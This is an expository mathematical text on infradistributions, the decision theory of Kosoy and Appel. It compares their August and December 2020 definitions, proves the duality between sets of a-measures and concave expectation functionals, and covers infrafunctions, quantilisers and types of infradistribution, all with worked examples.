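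Suppose instead that the only minimal point is (1, −0.5; 0.5). A reward of x on heads and y on tails then has the value x − 0.5y + 0.5, which falls as the reward on tails rises. Normalising the set also fails. The constants 0 and 1 have values 0.5 and 1, so we subtract 0.5 from the offset and divide by 0.5. The result, (2, −1; 0), is not an sa-measure because it gives a reward of 0 on heads and 1 on tails the value −1.

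In their work on decision theory, Kosoy and Appel discard the signed measures after the completion. They still need sa-measures to define the completion, because adding only a-measures would leave out points such as (½δ, ½).

The next condition limits the scale λ of the minimal points. Its strong form requires a single bound λ′ on all the scales, which also bounds the offsets. If some minimal point has offset b, then (0, b + λ′) lies above that point. Every a-measure with an offset greater than b + λ′ also lies above it, so such an a-measure cannot be minimal.

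The weak form only requires the worst-case expectation to be uniformly continuous, so a small enough change in the reward function always has a small effect, though not necessarily a proportional one. For example, in a world with a single outcome, a reward function is a number r between 0 and 1, and an a-measure is a pair (λ, b) with value λr + b. Let the minimal points be all pairs with λ ≥ ½ and b = 1/(4λ). The worst case for r = 0.25 is (1, 0.25), which gives 0.5. For r = 0.01 it is (5, 0.05), which gives 0.1. In general the worst-case expectation is √r. The scales λ have no upper bound because √r becomes ever steeper near zero, but √r is still uniformly continuous.

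Kosoy and Appel call a set an inframeasure if it meets all the conditions so far, with at least the weak form of the last one. They call it bounded if it also meets the strong form, which many of their proofs use. They keep the weak form because a sequence of bounded infradistributions can converge to an unbounded one. In the example, dropping every minimal point with a scale above 100 changes no value by more than 0.0025, and the approximation improves as the cut-off rises.

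An inframeasure is an infradistribution if it is also normalised, meaning that the constants 0 and 1 have worst-case expectations 0 and 1. An a-measure with scale λ and offset b gives the constant 0 the value b and the constant 1 the value λ + b, so the smallest b in the set must be 0 and the smallest λ + b must be 1. These minima may occur at different points. When c had value 0.5, the updated a-measures were (0.154, 0.615; 0.231) and (0.923, 0.308; 0). The second has b = 0, and the first has λ + b = 1. If the scales are unbounded, the set may not attain a minimum. In the square-root example, the offsets get as close to 0 as we like without reaching it.

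The rescaling in the last two steps of the update rule turns any inframeasure into an infradistribution, unless the constant functions 0 and 1 have the same expected value. It is like rescaling a bounded utility function so that its worst value is 0 and its best is 1.

### The December definition

The December definition allows every bounded continuous reward function, so rewards may be negative or greater than 1. Fewer points are now safe to add, meaning that they never lower a worst-case expectation. With f(x) = 2, the a-measure (δ, 0) has value 2 and (½δ, ½) has value 1.5, so adding the second point can lower the expectation. Adding mass can also lower it, if the mass is on an outcome with a negative reward. Only raising the offset is always safe, so the upper completion now adds only the pairs (0, b) with b ≥ 0.

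In an intermediate version, rewards are nonnegative but have no upper limit, and the completion adds a-measures. Across the versions, the more reward functions we allow, the fewer points the completion can add. Appel recalls that he and Kosoy changed their minds about three times over which completion to use.

| | August 2020 | December 2020 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions | Continuous, values in [0, 1] | Continuous and bounded | Say which expectations must agree |
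| Outcome space | Compact metric space | Polish space | Set how general the theory is |
| Members of the set | Sa-measures | A-measures | Make every value well behaved |
| Closed and convex | Required | Required | Make equivalent sets equal |
| Upper completion | Add any sa-measure | Raise b only | Make equivalent sets equal |
| Positive minimal points | Required | Automatic | Ensure that a higher reward never lowers the value |
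| Bounded scale | Optional, with a weaker condition in its place | Required, as part of compact projection | Limit how fast values can change |
| Mass stays within reach | Automatic on a compact space | Required, as part of compact projection | Replace the compactness of the space |
| Normalisation | 0 and 1 keep their values | 0 and 1 keep their values | Replace the total probability of 1 |

Compact projection means that, ignoring offsets, the measures in the set all lie in a compact set of measures. This requires a bound on their total mass and, for every ε > 0, a single compact subset of the outcome space that contains all but ε of the mass of every measure in the set.

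The compact subsets of the positive integers are the finite ones. The set of all distributions that give numbers above n a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, for every n, meets the condition. For example, the first ten integers have all but at most a thousandth of the probability under every distribution in the set. Complete ignorance about the integers, represented by the set of all distributions, does not meet the condition, because for any finite set of integers, some distribution puts all its probability on a larger number. The December definition therefore excludes some natural states of Knightian uncertainty, though it allows complete ignorance on a compact space.

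### What the change gained and what it cost

The December sets contain no signed measures, which simplifies many proofs and makes minimal points easy to find. To find one, we lower a point's offset until lowering it further would take the point out of the set. Another advantage is that the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, which compares two measures by their integrals of slowly varying functions, matches weak convergence for ordinary measures but not for signed ones.

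But Appel's main reason is that operations on infradistributions behave better. He spent a month trying to get the same results with rewards in [0, 1] before he gave up. For example, intersection, which combines the information in two sets, can go wrong in the August version. Suppose that under one hypothesis a coin always lands heads, and under another it always lands tails. In the December version, one set contains only points (1, 0; b) and the other only points (0, 1; b), so their intersection is empty, as it should be for two contradictory claims. In the August version, upper completion adds both (0, 0; 1) and (1, 1; 0) to each set. The intersection is then a valid infradistribution, which assigns the value min(x + y, 1) to rewards x on heads and y on tails, so a bet on heads and a bet on tails are each worth 1.

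However, with the larger class of reward functions, the December definition counts some sets as different infradistributions even though an agent whose rewards lie in [0, 1] could never tell them apart. For example, in the world with one outcome, take the set whose only minimal point is (1, 0) and the set whose minimal points are (1, 0), (½, ½) and their mixtures. For a reward r, their worst-case expectations are r and min(r, ½r + ½), which are equal for every reward up to 1 and differ above it. At r = 2 they are 2 and 1.5.

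Normalisation also becomes more arbitrary. When rewards lie in [0, 1], the constants 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible reward functions, so fixing their values is natural. Without those limits there is no best reward, and one could equally well require the constant −1 or 10 to keep its value. The second set above gives a guaranteed reward of 10 the value 5.5. Kosoy and Appel kept the old rule but left open whether a better one exists. They also had to give up isotonic infradistributions, a type connected with proper scoring rules (payments that reward honest forecasts), because these behave well only when rewards lie in [0, 1].

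They considered extending the theory to discontinuous reward functions, which would let an agent update on any measurable event, but decided not to. The extension would require measures that are only finitely additive, meaning that the masses of infinitely many separate pieces need not add up to the mass of the whole. For example, such a measure can give each integer a mass of 0 and the set of all integers a mass of 1.

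On a compact space, we can translate between the two definitions when the scale is bounded. Adding all sa-measures to a December set gives an August set with the same values for rewards in [0, 1]. To go the other way, we take the closed convex hull of the minimal points of a bounded August set and then allow higher offsets. The square-root example has no December counterpart because its scales are unbounded.

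## The duality between sets and expectation functionals

So far we have computed worst-case expectations from a set of a-measures. We can also rebuild the set from those expectations alone, so we can specify a hypothesis in whichever form is easier to write down. Kosoy and Appel call this correspondence Legendre–Fenchel duality. Mathematicians working on financial risk measures have proved closely related results.

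In the December version, the set form of an infradistribution is a set H of a-measures that meets the December conditions. The functional form is a function h that gives a number to every bounded continuous reward function and has five properties:

1. It is monotone, so raising a reward never lowers the value.
2. It is concave.
3. It is Lipschitz.
4. It is normalised: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
5. It has compact almost-support, a condition that matters only on non-compact spaces.

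Two formulas connect the forms:

h(f) = the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H,

H = the set of all (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f.

The second formula keeps every pair whose value never falls below h. By the theorem, the two formulas are inverses of each other. If h is also linear, it is the expected value under a single probability distribution. In terms of functionals, infradistributions therefore generalize probability distributions by requiring h to be concave instead of linear.

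### Recovering the coin's set

Suppose we know only the functional of the coin whose chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6:

h(f) = min(0.3x + 0.7y, 0.6x + 0.4y).

We want all the points (m₁, m₂; b) with m₁x + m₂y + b ≥ h(f) for all x and y.

First, for constant rewards x = y = c, we have h(f) = c. If the total mass m₁ + m₂ were 0.9, c = 1000 would require b ≥ 100, c = 10,000 would require b ≥ 1000, and no b would be enough for every c. If the total mass were 1.1, large negative rewards would also require arbitrarily large b. So the total mass is 1.

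The next reward function f is t on heads and 0 on tails. For positive t, h(f) = 0.3t, and the inequality holds for arbitrarily large t only if m₁ ≥ 0.3. For negative t, h(f) = 0.6t, and the same argument gives m₁ ≤ 0.6. Setting f = 0 gives b ≥ 0. The remaining points are (p, 1 − p; b) with p between 0.3 and 0.6 and b ≥ 0, and they all satisfy every inequality. They are the original coins and the points that upper completion adds.

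The measure (0.8, 0.2) does not belong to this set with any offset. A reward of −1 on heads would require b ≥ 0.2, and a reward of −10 would require b ≥ 2. If rewards must lie in [0, 1], however, the strictest requirement comes from the bet on tails, where h is 0.4 and the measure gives 0.2. The measure then enters with b = 0.2, in agreement with the August upper completion:

(0.8, 0.2; 0.2) = (0.6, 0.4; 0) + (0.2, −0.2; 0.2),

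where the last term is an sa-measure. The table gives the smallest offset for this and some other measures.

| Measure on (heads, tails) | Smallest b, any bounded rewards | Smallest b, rewards in [0, 1] | Reward in [0, 1] that requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.55) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | none is enough | 0.2 | (0, 1) |
| (0.4, 0.4) | none is enough | 0.2 | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.6) | none is enough | 0 | (0, 0) |
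| (0, 0) | none is enough | 1 | (1, 1) |

### The convex conjugate

The condition m(f) + b ≥ h(f) is the same as b ≥ h(f) − m(f). The smallest offset that a measure m can have in H is therefore

b*(m) = the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over all f,

and H consists of the pairs with b ≥ b*(m).

Kosoy and Appel write this with the convex conjugate, a standard tool of optimisation. The conjugate of a convex function u is u*(m), the supremum of m(f) − u(f) over all f. Since h is concave, they first define h′(f) = −h(−f), which is convex because its graph is the graph of h rotated by half a turn. For the coin, h′(f) = max(0.3x + 0.7y, 0.6x + 0.4y), the best-case expectation. Their formula for the set is b ≥ (h′)*(m), where (h′)*(m) is the supremum of m(f) + h(−f). Since f ranges over all reward functions, we can replace f with −f, which turns the expression into h(f) − m(f). So their formula gives the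 same set.

The lecture notes *Convex conjugates, and Marginal duality* (Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, 2026) explain the conjugate geometrically. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. The conjugate determines the highest affine function with a given slope that lies below a convex function. For a concave h, m(f) + b*(m) is likewise the lowest affine function with slope m that lies above h. Each point of H is an affine function that lies above h, and the points on the lower boundary of H are those that cannot be lowered without falling below h somewhere.

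The square-root example shows this with a single outcome, where a reward function is one number r between 0 and 1 and h(r) = √r. For a slope λ of at least ½, the difference √r − λr is greatest at r = 1/(4λ²), where it equals 1/(4λ), the offset of the minimal points of that set. For a slope below ½, the difference is greatest at r = 1, so b* is 1 − λ. The points (λ, 1 − λ) are not minimal, because they equal (½, ½) with some of its mass exchanged for offset.

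### Which condition matches which

Each restriction on h corresponds to a restriction on H. The table uses the December definition.

| Condition on H | Condition on h |
|---|---|
| H is not empty | No value is +∞ |
| No measure has negative mass | h is monotone |
| Every scale λ is at most L | h is Lipschitz with constant L |
| Some compact set of measures contains every m | h is Lipschitz and has compact almost-support |
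| The smallest b is 0 and the smallest λ + b is 1 | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 |

The table omits concavity because the worst case over any set of a-measures is concave, even if the set contains only two coins. It also omits closure, convexity and upper completeness, because they only select the largest of the sets with the same h.

### Why the formulas undo each other

Suppose first that the outcome space X is compact. It is easy to check that the worst-case expectations of a set H have the properties in the table. For example, the Lipschitz bound holds for the same reason as for a credal set, with the largest scale in place of 1.

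Now we start with H, compute h, and form the set of all points whose values are never below h. This set contains H by the definition of h. We use the Hahn–Banach theorem, as before, to show that it contains nothing else. For a point (m₀, b₀) outside H, the theorem gives a linear function m(f) + cb whose value at (m₀, b₀) is strictly below its infimum over H. Here f is continuous and may take any values, and c ≥ 0 by upper completeness.

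If c is positive, dividing by it gives a reward function f/c that has a lower value under (m₀, b₀) than under h. If c = 0, the function does not depend on the offset, and m₀(f) is below m(f) for every m in H by at least some fixed gap, say 0.01. Multiplying f by t increases the gap to 0.01t. Offsets in H are never negative, so once 0.01t exceeds b₀, tf has a lower value under (m₀, b₀) than under h. In both cases, the second formula excludes (m₀, b₀).

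For the other direction, we start with h, form H, and have to show that the worst-case expectations of H equal h. They cannot be lower, since every point of H has values of at least h. But if H has too few points, they could be higher than h at some reward function f₀.

The pairs (f, r) with r ≤ h(f) form the region on and under the graph of h. This region is convex because h is concave, and closed because h is continuous. Let r₀ be a number slightly above h(f₀). The point (f₀, r₀) lies outside the region, so by the Hahn–Banach theorem a hyperplane separates the two. The hyperplane cannot be vertical, because the region contains points under every f. It is therefore the graph of an affine function ℓ(f) + b, which is at least h everywhere and less than r₀ at f₀.

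We still need to show that ℓ comes from an a-measure. By the Riesz representation theorem, every continuous linear functional of f on a compact space is the integral m(f) against some signed measure m, so ℓ(f) = m(f) + b for some constant b. Since ℓ is never below h, b = ℓ(0) ≥ h(0) = 0. To show that m has no negative mass, suppose that m(g) = −0.01 for some reward function g that is never negative. Since h is monotone, −0.01t + b = ℓ(tg) ≥ h(tg) ≥ 0 for every positive t, which is false for large t. So (m, b) is an a-measure in H that gives f₀ a value below r₀. Since r₀ can be as close to h(f₀) as we like, the infimum of m(f₀) + b over H is h(f₀).

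This second half is the Fenchel–Moreau theorem stated for concave functions. In the usual form, a closed convex function equals the conjugate of its conjugate, which is the supremum of the affine functions below it. TTIC derives the theorem from the fact that a closed convex set is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it.

The proof fails without continuity. In a world with one outcome and rewards in [0, 1], let h(0) = 0 and h(r) = ½ + ½r for r above 0. This h is concave, monotone and normalised, but it jumps at 0. Every affine function above it has an offset of at least ½, so the worst case over the set at r = 0 is ½, while h(0) = 0.

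The Lipschitz constant L bounds every scale λ, by a similar argument with large negative rewards. For a constant reward of −t, the value −λt + b must be at least h(−t), which is at least −Lt. The inequality −λt + b ≥ −Lt holds for every positive t only if λ ≤ L.

### The harder proof for rewards between 0 and 1

In the August version, h is defined on all continuous functions but, because of upper completion, equals −∞ on any function with a value outside [0, 1]. If f(x) = 1.2 at some outcome x, exchanging 100 units of mass at x for an offset of 100 changes the value by 100 − 120 = −20, and larger exchanges lower it without limit.

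The formulas stay the same, but we can no longer use large multiples of a reward function to rule out negative mass or steep slopes. H now contains points with both, so we have to prove that none of them is minimal.

Suppose (m, b) is in H and m has a total negative mass of n. Deleting the negative mass and reducing the offset by n does not raise the value of any reward function in [0, 1], because the negative mass subtracted at most n. The new point is still in H. For any f, let g equal 1 where m is negative and f elsewhere (continuous functions can approximate g as closely as necessary). The new point's value at f equals the old point's value at g, which is at least h(g), and h(g) ≥ h(f) because h is monotone. For the coin, this turns (−0.7, 0.7; 1) into (0, 0.7; 0.3).

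Showing that a minimal affine function has scale at most L, the Lipschitz constant of h, takes more work. Let A be an affine function above h whose scale exceeds L. If A does not touch the graph of h, we can lower its offset, so it is not minimal. If it touches the graph at some f*, Kosoy and Appel draw an upward-opening cone from the point of contact with sides of slope L. The graph of h cannot enter the cone, because h is never steeper than L. They take the convex hull of the cone and the region above A, and show that it does not meet the region under h. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a hyperplane separates the hull from the region under h. This hyperplane lies between h and A, and its slope is at most L because it stays out of the cone. Since A is steeper than L, the hyperplane is not A, so A is not minimal. For example, with one outcome and h(r) = r, the function 2r touches h at 0 but is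 too steep, and r lies below it.

### What goes wrong on a non-compact space

The step from ℓ to a measure used the compactness of X. On the positive integers, which are not compact, some continuous linear functionals on the bounded functions are integrals against finitely additive measures but not against ordinary (countably additive) ones.

To see how this affects h, let h(f) be the lower limit of the sequence f(1), f(2), …, which is the smallest value that the sequence keeps returning to, exactly or approximately. For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … it is 0. This h is concave, monotone, normalised and Lipschitz with constant 1, so it satisfies all the conditions that suffice on a compact space, but its H is empty. Suppose (m, b) were in H, and let fₙ be 0 up to n and 1 afterwards. The lower limit of t·fₙ is t, so t times the mass of m beyond n, plus b, must be at least t. This holds for every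 t only if m has a mass of at least 1 beyond n. A countably additive measure with finite total mass cannot satisfy this for every n, because its mass beyond n shrinks to 0 as n grows. The lower limit is instead the worst case over a set of finitely additive measures, all of which give each individual integer a mass of 0.

Compact almost-support excludes this functional. It requires that, for every ε > 0, there is a compact set C such that

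|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε × (the largest difference between f and g)

whenever f and g agree on C. In other words, what a reward function does outside C hardly matters. For the set of distributions that give integers above n a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, two reward functions that agree on the first ten integers and differ by at most 5 elsewhere have worst cases within 5/1024, or about 0.005, of each other. The lower limit fails the condition. The constant 0 and the function f₁₀ agree on the first ten integers, but their lower limits are 0 and 1, and the same happens for any finite set.

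The condition also gives the missing step of the proof. Let ℓ(f) + b be an affine function above h, and let f be 0 on C and take values between −1 and 1. Then h(tf) ≥ −εt, so tℓ(f) + b ≥ −εt for every positive t, and letting t → ∞ gives ℓ(f) ≥ −ε. The same argument for −f gives ℓ(f) ≤ ε. So ℓ depends very little on a function's values outside a compact set. If such a compact set exists for every ε, then ℓ is the integral against a countably additive measure.

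### The error in the December proof and its repair

Appel's December proof instead applied the Hahn–Banach theorem to the space of bounded continuous functions with the wrong topology, in which fₙ converges to f if the largest difference between them shrinks to 0. Appel noticed the mistake when he tried to work out which a-measures give the lower limit.

He needed strict convergence. A sequence of test functions converges strictly to f if it is uniformly bounded and converges to f uniformly on every compact set. The functions that are 0 up to n and 1 afterwards converge strictly to 0, although their largest value is always 1.

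If μₙ converges weakly to μ and fₙ converges strictly to f, then μₙ(fₙ) converges to μ(f), so expected values behave well when the distribution and the reward function change together. This result needs both conditions in the definition of strict convergence, a common bound and uniform convergence on compact sets. To see why the bound is needed, let fₙ be 2ⁿ at the integer n and 0 elsewhere, and let μ give each positive integer k probability 2⁻ᵏ. On any finite set fₙ is eventually 0, but its expected value is always 1. To see why uniform convergence is needed, let fₙ be a spike on [0, 1] with height 1 at 1/n, narrow enough that fₙ is eventually 0 at each point. The distributions concentrated at 1/n converge weakly to the one concentrated at 0, but their expected values of fₙ are always 1.

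Appel split continuity under strict convergence into two parts, which he took from domain theory. A functional h is continuous from above if, whenever test functions decrease to a test function f at every point, their values under h decrease to h(f). Continuity from below is the same condition for increasing functions. The general definitions use directed families, which generalise sequences. The repaired theorem says that a concave, monotone functional with Lipschitz constant 1 and h(0) ≥ 0 comes from a set of a-measures exactly when it is continuous from above.

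One direction has a short proof. If a sequence of functions decreases to a limit, their values under a single a-measure decrease to the value of the limit, by the monotone convergence theorem. The same holds for the infimum over a set of a-measures, because the infima over functions and over a-measures can be taken in either order. Taking the infimum over a-measures does not always preserve continuity from below, as these three functionals on the positive integers show.

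| Functional | Value of "0 up to n, then 1", which decreases to 0 | Value of "1 up to n, then 0", which increases to 1 | Set of a-measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case when numbers above n have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ | 0 | 1 − 2⁻ⁿ | Compact, apart from higher offsets |
| Smallest value of f, or complete ignorance | 0 | 0 | All distributions, with any offset |
| Lower limit of f | 1 | 0 | None |

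Continuity from below ensures that the set is small enough for compactness arguments. For the functionals in the repaired theorem, Appel proved that the following are equivalent:

- h is continuous in the strict topology, the topology on test functions that goes with strict convergence.
- h is continuous from above and from below.
- For every bound B and every ε > 0, there is a compact set C such that any two test functions that agree on C and stay between −B and B have values within ε of each other.
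- h comes from a set of a-measures, and for every cap on b, the minimal points with offsets up to the cap lie in a compact set.

The complicated condition that Kosoy and Appel had added by hand in December is therefore close to plain continuity, except that C may now depend on the bound B. One example that separates the two is the functional h(f) defined as the minimum of f(n) + n − 1 over the positive integers n. For rewards between −5 and 5, integers above 11 never affect the minimum, since f(n) + n − 1 is then more than 5 and f(1) is at most 5. So h is continuous. It has no compact almost-support in the December sense, because a sufficiently negative reward at any n, however large, lowers the minimum. Its measures also lie in no compact set, since its minimal points include, for every n, the distribution concentrated at n with offset n − 1. It still satisfies Appel's 2022 definition.

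He suspects that some functionals preserve the limit of every strictly convergent sequence without being continuous. For functionals that come from a set of a-measures, checking sequences is enough. If rewards lie in [0, 1], continuity from above still determines whether a functional comes from a set, but some of the other equivalences fail.

### Domains

A domain is a partially ordered set in which higher elements contain more information. For example, the finite and infinite strings of bits form a domain in which each string is below its continuations. As a computation prints bits, its output moves up this order, and it stops at a finite string if the computation never finishes the next bit. Appel wanted infradistributions over domains to represent uncertainty about the results of computations.

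Test functions on a domain must be monotone. On a domain with two elements, "nothing yet" and "finished", the function that is 0 on the first and 1 on the second is allowed, but its negative is not, because it decreases from 0 to −1. The test functions therefore form a cone and not a vector space, so the usual Hahn–Banach theorem, which requires a vector space, does not apply.

Appel adapted a theorem of Walter Roth, who had extended the Hahn–Banach theorem to cones. In Appel's version, if a concave function that is continuous from below (Scott-continuous, in domain theory) lies under a convex one, there is an affine function between them that is also continuous from below. To recover h at a test function f₀, let the convex function equal h(f₀) at f₀ and +∞ elsewhere. The affine function between them lies above h and equals it at f₀. So h is again the infimum of the affine functions above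 it, and the duality holds for the class of domains that Appel considered most likely to be usable on a computer.

### Infrafunctions

The expected value m(f) is linear in both the reward function f and the measure m. The geometry of hyperplanes above a concave function is the same whichever of the two we vary. If we exchange them, we get infrafunctions.

An infrafunction gives each probability distribution μ the smallest expected value μ(f) over a set of reward functions f. Here the agent is uncertain about the rewards and chooses the distribution, for example by randomising among actions. On a compact metric space, Appel proved a duality between certain sets of continuous functions and certain concave functions of μ. The sets are closed and convex, and contain every continuous function that lies above one of their members. The concave functions may take the value −∞ and are upper semicontinuous,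 which means that their value at a limit is never below the limit of their values. He conjectured that continuous concave functions correspond to the sets whose minimal functions have a compact closure.

Suppose an agent chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise, and its score is 4p(1 − p). The tangent line at p = q has height 4(1 − q)² at p = 1 and 4q² at p = 0. Because the score is concave in p, it equals the lowest expected reward over the reward functions that assign 4(1 − q)² to A and 4q² to B, for q between 0 and 1. For p = 0.5, the minimum is at q = 0.5, where both actions have reward 1, so the score is 1.

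With a single reward function, randomising is never better than choosing the best action, but here an even mixture scores 1 and either action alone scores 0. Appel was interested in this because an agent that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove any randomisation that lowers its reward. An agent with an infrafunction may have no such reason.

A quantiliser is an agent that takes a reference distribution ν over actions, keeps only the actions that score best on some reward function U, and samples from ν restricted to those. Jessica Taylor and Kosoy had shown earlier that this is the best response to the worst case when the true reward function could be any V whose average distance from U under ν is at most ε. The worst-case score of a distribution μ is then μ(U) minus ε times the largest ratio of μ to ν.

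Let ν be uniform over four actions, with U = (1, 0.9, 0.2, 0) and ε = 0.1. The true rewards may differ from U by 0.4 in total.

| Choose evenly among | Average of U | Largest ratio of μ to ν | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action only | 1 | 4 | 0.6 |
| The best two | 0.95 | 2 | 0.75 |
| The best three | 0.7 | 4/3 | 0.567 |
| All four | 0.525 | 1 | 0.425 |

An even choice between the best two actions has the highest score of any distribution. Appel generalised the result to other measures of the distance between U and V. With the root-mean-square distance, the best distribution weights each action in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold. If the limit ε applies to the largest difference instead of the average, the agent takes the best action that has nonzero probability under ν.

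Infrafunctions also need an update rule that keeps the agent from regretting its earlier choices after an observation. As with sets of a-measures, the right update depends on what the agent would have done after other observations. If it would have done well on a reward function after those observations, that function is less likely to determine the worst case, so the agent can give it less attention.

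## Types of infradistribution, from sharp to general

In a credal set, every minimal point has scale 1 and offset 0. Updating the set usually breaks at least one of these conditions, but a weaker one may still hold, such as "every offset is 0". Kosoy and Appel classify infradistributions by which conditions on the scale λ and offset b hold at every minimal point. By duality, each condition corresponds to an identity for the functional h. The table uses the December definition, in which f may be any bounded continuous reward function. In the identities, a is any nonnegative number and c is any constant.

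| Type | Minimal points | Identity for h |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz | λ ≤ 1 | h(f) changes by at most the largest change in f |
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c + f) = c + h(f), or just h(c) = c |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) |
| Sharp | All probability distributions on a compact set C of outcomes | h(f) = the smallest value of f on C |
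| Probability distribution | A single point (μ, 0) | h is linear |

The identity for the cohomogeneous type is easier to read in terms of shortfalls from 1. Halving a reward function's shortfall at every outcome also halves the shortfall of its value. A homogeneous h scales in the same way from 0, so halving a reward function halves its value.

### How the types are related

Sharp infradistributions and probability distributions are crisp, and crisp infradistributions are homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive. Cohomogeneous infradistributions are 1-Lipschitz because λ = 1 − b ≤ 1, and C-additive ones are 1-Lipschitz because λ = 1.

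Any two of homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive together imply crisp:

- If b = 0 and λ + b = 1, then λ = 1.
- If b = 0 and λ = 1, the point already has the crisp form.
- If λ + b = 1 and λ = 1, then b = 0.

An infradistribution that is both homogeneous and 1-Lipschitz is also crisp. Normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1 at every point, so λ ≥ 1 when b = 0, and the Lipschitz condition gives λ ≤ 1.

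None of the single implications can be reversed. The coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.6 is crisp but neither sharp nor a single distribution. The a-measures (1, 0; 0) and (0, 1; 0.2) and their mixtures give an example that is C-additive but not crisp. A reward of x on heads and y on tails has the value min(x, y + 0.2). The example is C-additive because all the scales are 1, and it is not crisp because tails has a bonus of 0.2.

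### Proof for the homogeneous type

Suppose first that every minimal point has b = 0. Then h(af) is the infimum of m(af) = a·m(f) over the minimal points, so h(af) = a·h(f).

Now suppose that h(af) = a·h(f) for all a ≥ 0, and let (m, b) be any point of H. Its value is never below h, so for every reward function f and every t > 0,

t·m(f) + b ≥ h(tf) = t·h(f).

Dividing by t gives m(f) + b/t ≥ h(f), and letting t go to infinity gives m(f) ≥ h(f). This holds for every f, so (m, 0) is also in H. If b is positive, (m, b) is therefore not minimal, because (m, 0) has the same m and a lower offset.

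The proof for the cohomogeneous type is the same, except that it moves away from the constant function 1 instead of 0. It shows that (m, 1 − λ) belongs to H whenever (m, b) does.

To check whether an infradistribution is C-additive, it is enough to look at constant functions. If h(c) = c for every constant c, then λ = 1 at every minimal point, by the same argument that showed the coin's measures have total mass 1. Conversely, if λ = 1 at every minimal point, adding c to a reward function adds c to its value at each of those points.

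The argument from constants works only if rewards can lie outside [0, 1]. For rewards between 0 and 1, h(c) = c is a much weaker condition than h(c + f) = c + h(f), as the next example shows.

### The three updated sets

In the three-outcome game, the agent starts with the crisp set generated by μ1 and μ2, then learns that c did not happen. The reward g at c determines the type of the updated set. The table gives the scale and offset of the updated set's two corners, and the values of three constant rewards.

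| g | (λ, b) from μ1 | (λ, b) from μ2 | h(−1) | h(0.5) | h(2) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0) | −1.6 | 0.5 | 2 | Homogeneous |
| 0.5 | (0.769, 0.231) | (1.231, 0) | −1.231 | 0.615 | 1.769 | None of the above |
| 1 | (0.625, 0.375) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 1.625 | Cohomogeneous, so 1-Lipschitz |

None of the three sets is C-additive, because each changes the value of some constant. The set for g = 0 does satisfy h(c) = c for every constant c between 0 and 1, but even with rewards in that range, adding a constant can change the value by a different amount. For example, a reward of 0.5 on b alone has value 0.2, and adding 0.5 to both outcomes raises the value to 0.9, an increase of 0.7.

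The 0.615 in the middle row comes from the rescaling. A reward of 0.5 on a and b, together with the 0.5 at c, is 0.5 everywhere, so its value before the update was 0.5. The update subtracts z = 0.1 and divides by P = 0.65, which gives 0.4/0.65 ≈ 0.615. In general, h is concave with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, so h(k) ≥ k for any constant k between 0 and 1, and h(k) ≤ k for any other constant.

### Which updates preserve which type

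Updating preserves few of these properties. A homogeneous infradistribution stays homogeneous if g = 0, because the update adds nothing to the offsets. A cohomogeneous one stays cohomogeneous if g = 1. Replacing m with L·m removes mass m(1 − L), and the update adds the same amount to the offset, so the raw update leaves λ + b = 1. Subtracting z reduces every sum to 1 − z, which equals P, so dividing by P restores the sum to 1.

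A crisp set is both homogeneous and cohomogeneous, so it stays homogeneous under g = 0 and cohomogeneous under g = 1, as in the table. It generally loses the other properties, including crispness. An ordinary probability distribution remains one for every g.

If all the distributions in a crisp set give the observation the same probability, the scales stay equal, and rescaling makes them all 1. The updated set is then C-additive, and it is also crisp if the offsets are equal. In the game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, heads has probability one half in both environments. If the agent would have said "tails" after tails, the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. After rescaling, both scales are 1 and the offsets are 0.5 and 0, so the updated set is C-additive but not crisp.

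Whether an update gives a sharp result can depend on the range of rewards. Suppose the agent is completely ignorant about a, b and c, and then learns "not c". With g = 0 the update fails, since one of the distributions puts all its probability on c. With g = 1 the new value of a reward of x on a and y on b is min(x, y, 1). For rewards in [0, 1] this is min(x, y), which is complete ignorance about the two remaining outcomes. If rewards can exceed 1, the value is capped at 1, so the updated set is not sharp.

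Kosoy and Appel recommend g = 1 over g = 0 for an agent that does not care what happens if the observation does not occur, because they think it makes more sense for the distributions that made the observation likely to determine the worst case.

### What the scale and offset could mean

Each type suits a different view about which departures from a probability distribution make sense.

Homogeneous infradistributions are sets of measures, and they suit someone who accepts measures of any size but objects to guaranteed reward (offsets). The 1-Lipschitz type suits someone who accepts offsets but not a scale above 1. A scale of 0.7 can mean a 30% chance of never reaching the situation, but a scale of 1.6 has no such interpretation. Limiting the scale to 1 also prevents it from growing over repeated operations, whereas a scale of 1.6 at each of ten successive stages could multiply to about 110.

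In the cohomogeneous type, the offset b is also a probability. The agent faces the distribution μ with probability λ, and with probability b = 1 − λ the experiment never starts and the agent receives a reward of 1. The entropy that Kosoy and Appel define for infradistributions on finitely many outcomes depends only on the minimal points with λ + b = 1, and all minimal points of this type meet that condition. The entropy of a credal set is the highest entropy of any distribution in it. A coin with a chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, the same as a coin with p = 0.3. The interval from 0.3 to 0.6 contains the fair coin, so its entropy is 1 bit.

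A C-additive infradistribution is built from probability distributions, each with its own constant bonus. Adding a constant to a function then adds the same constant to its expectation. Later constructions need this property so that a joint infradistribution on two variables has the original infradistribution as its marginal on the first variable.

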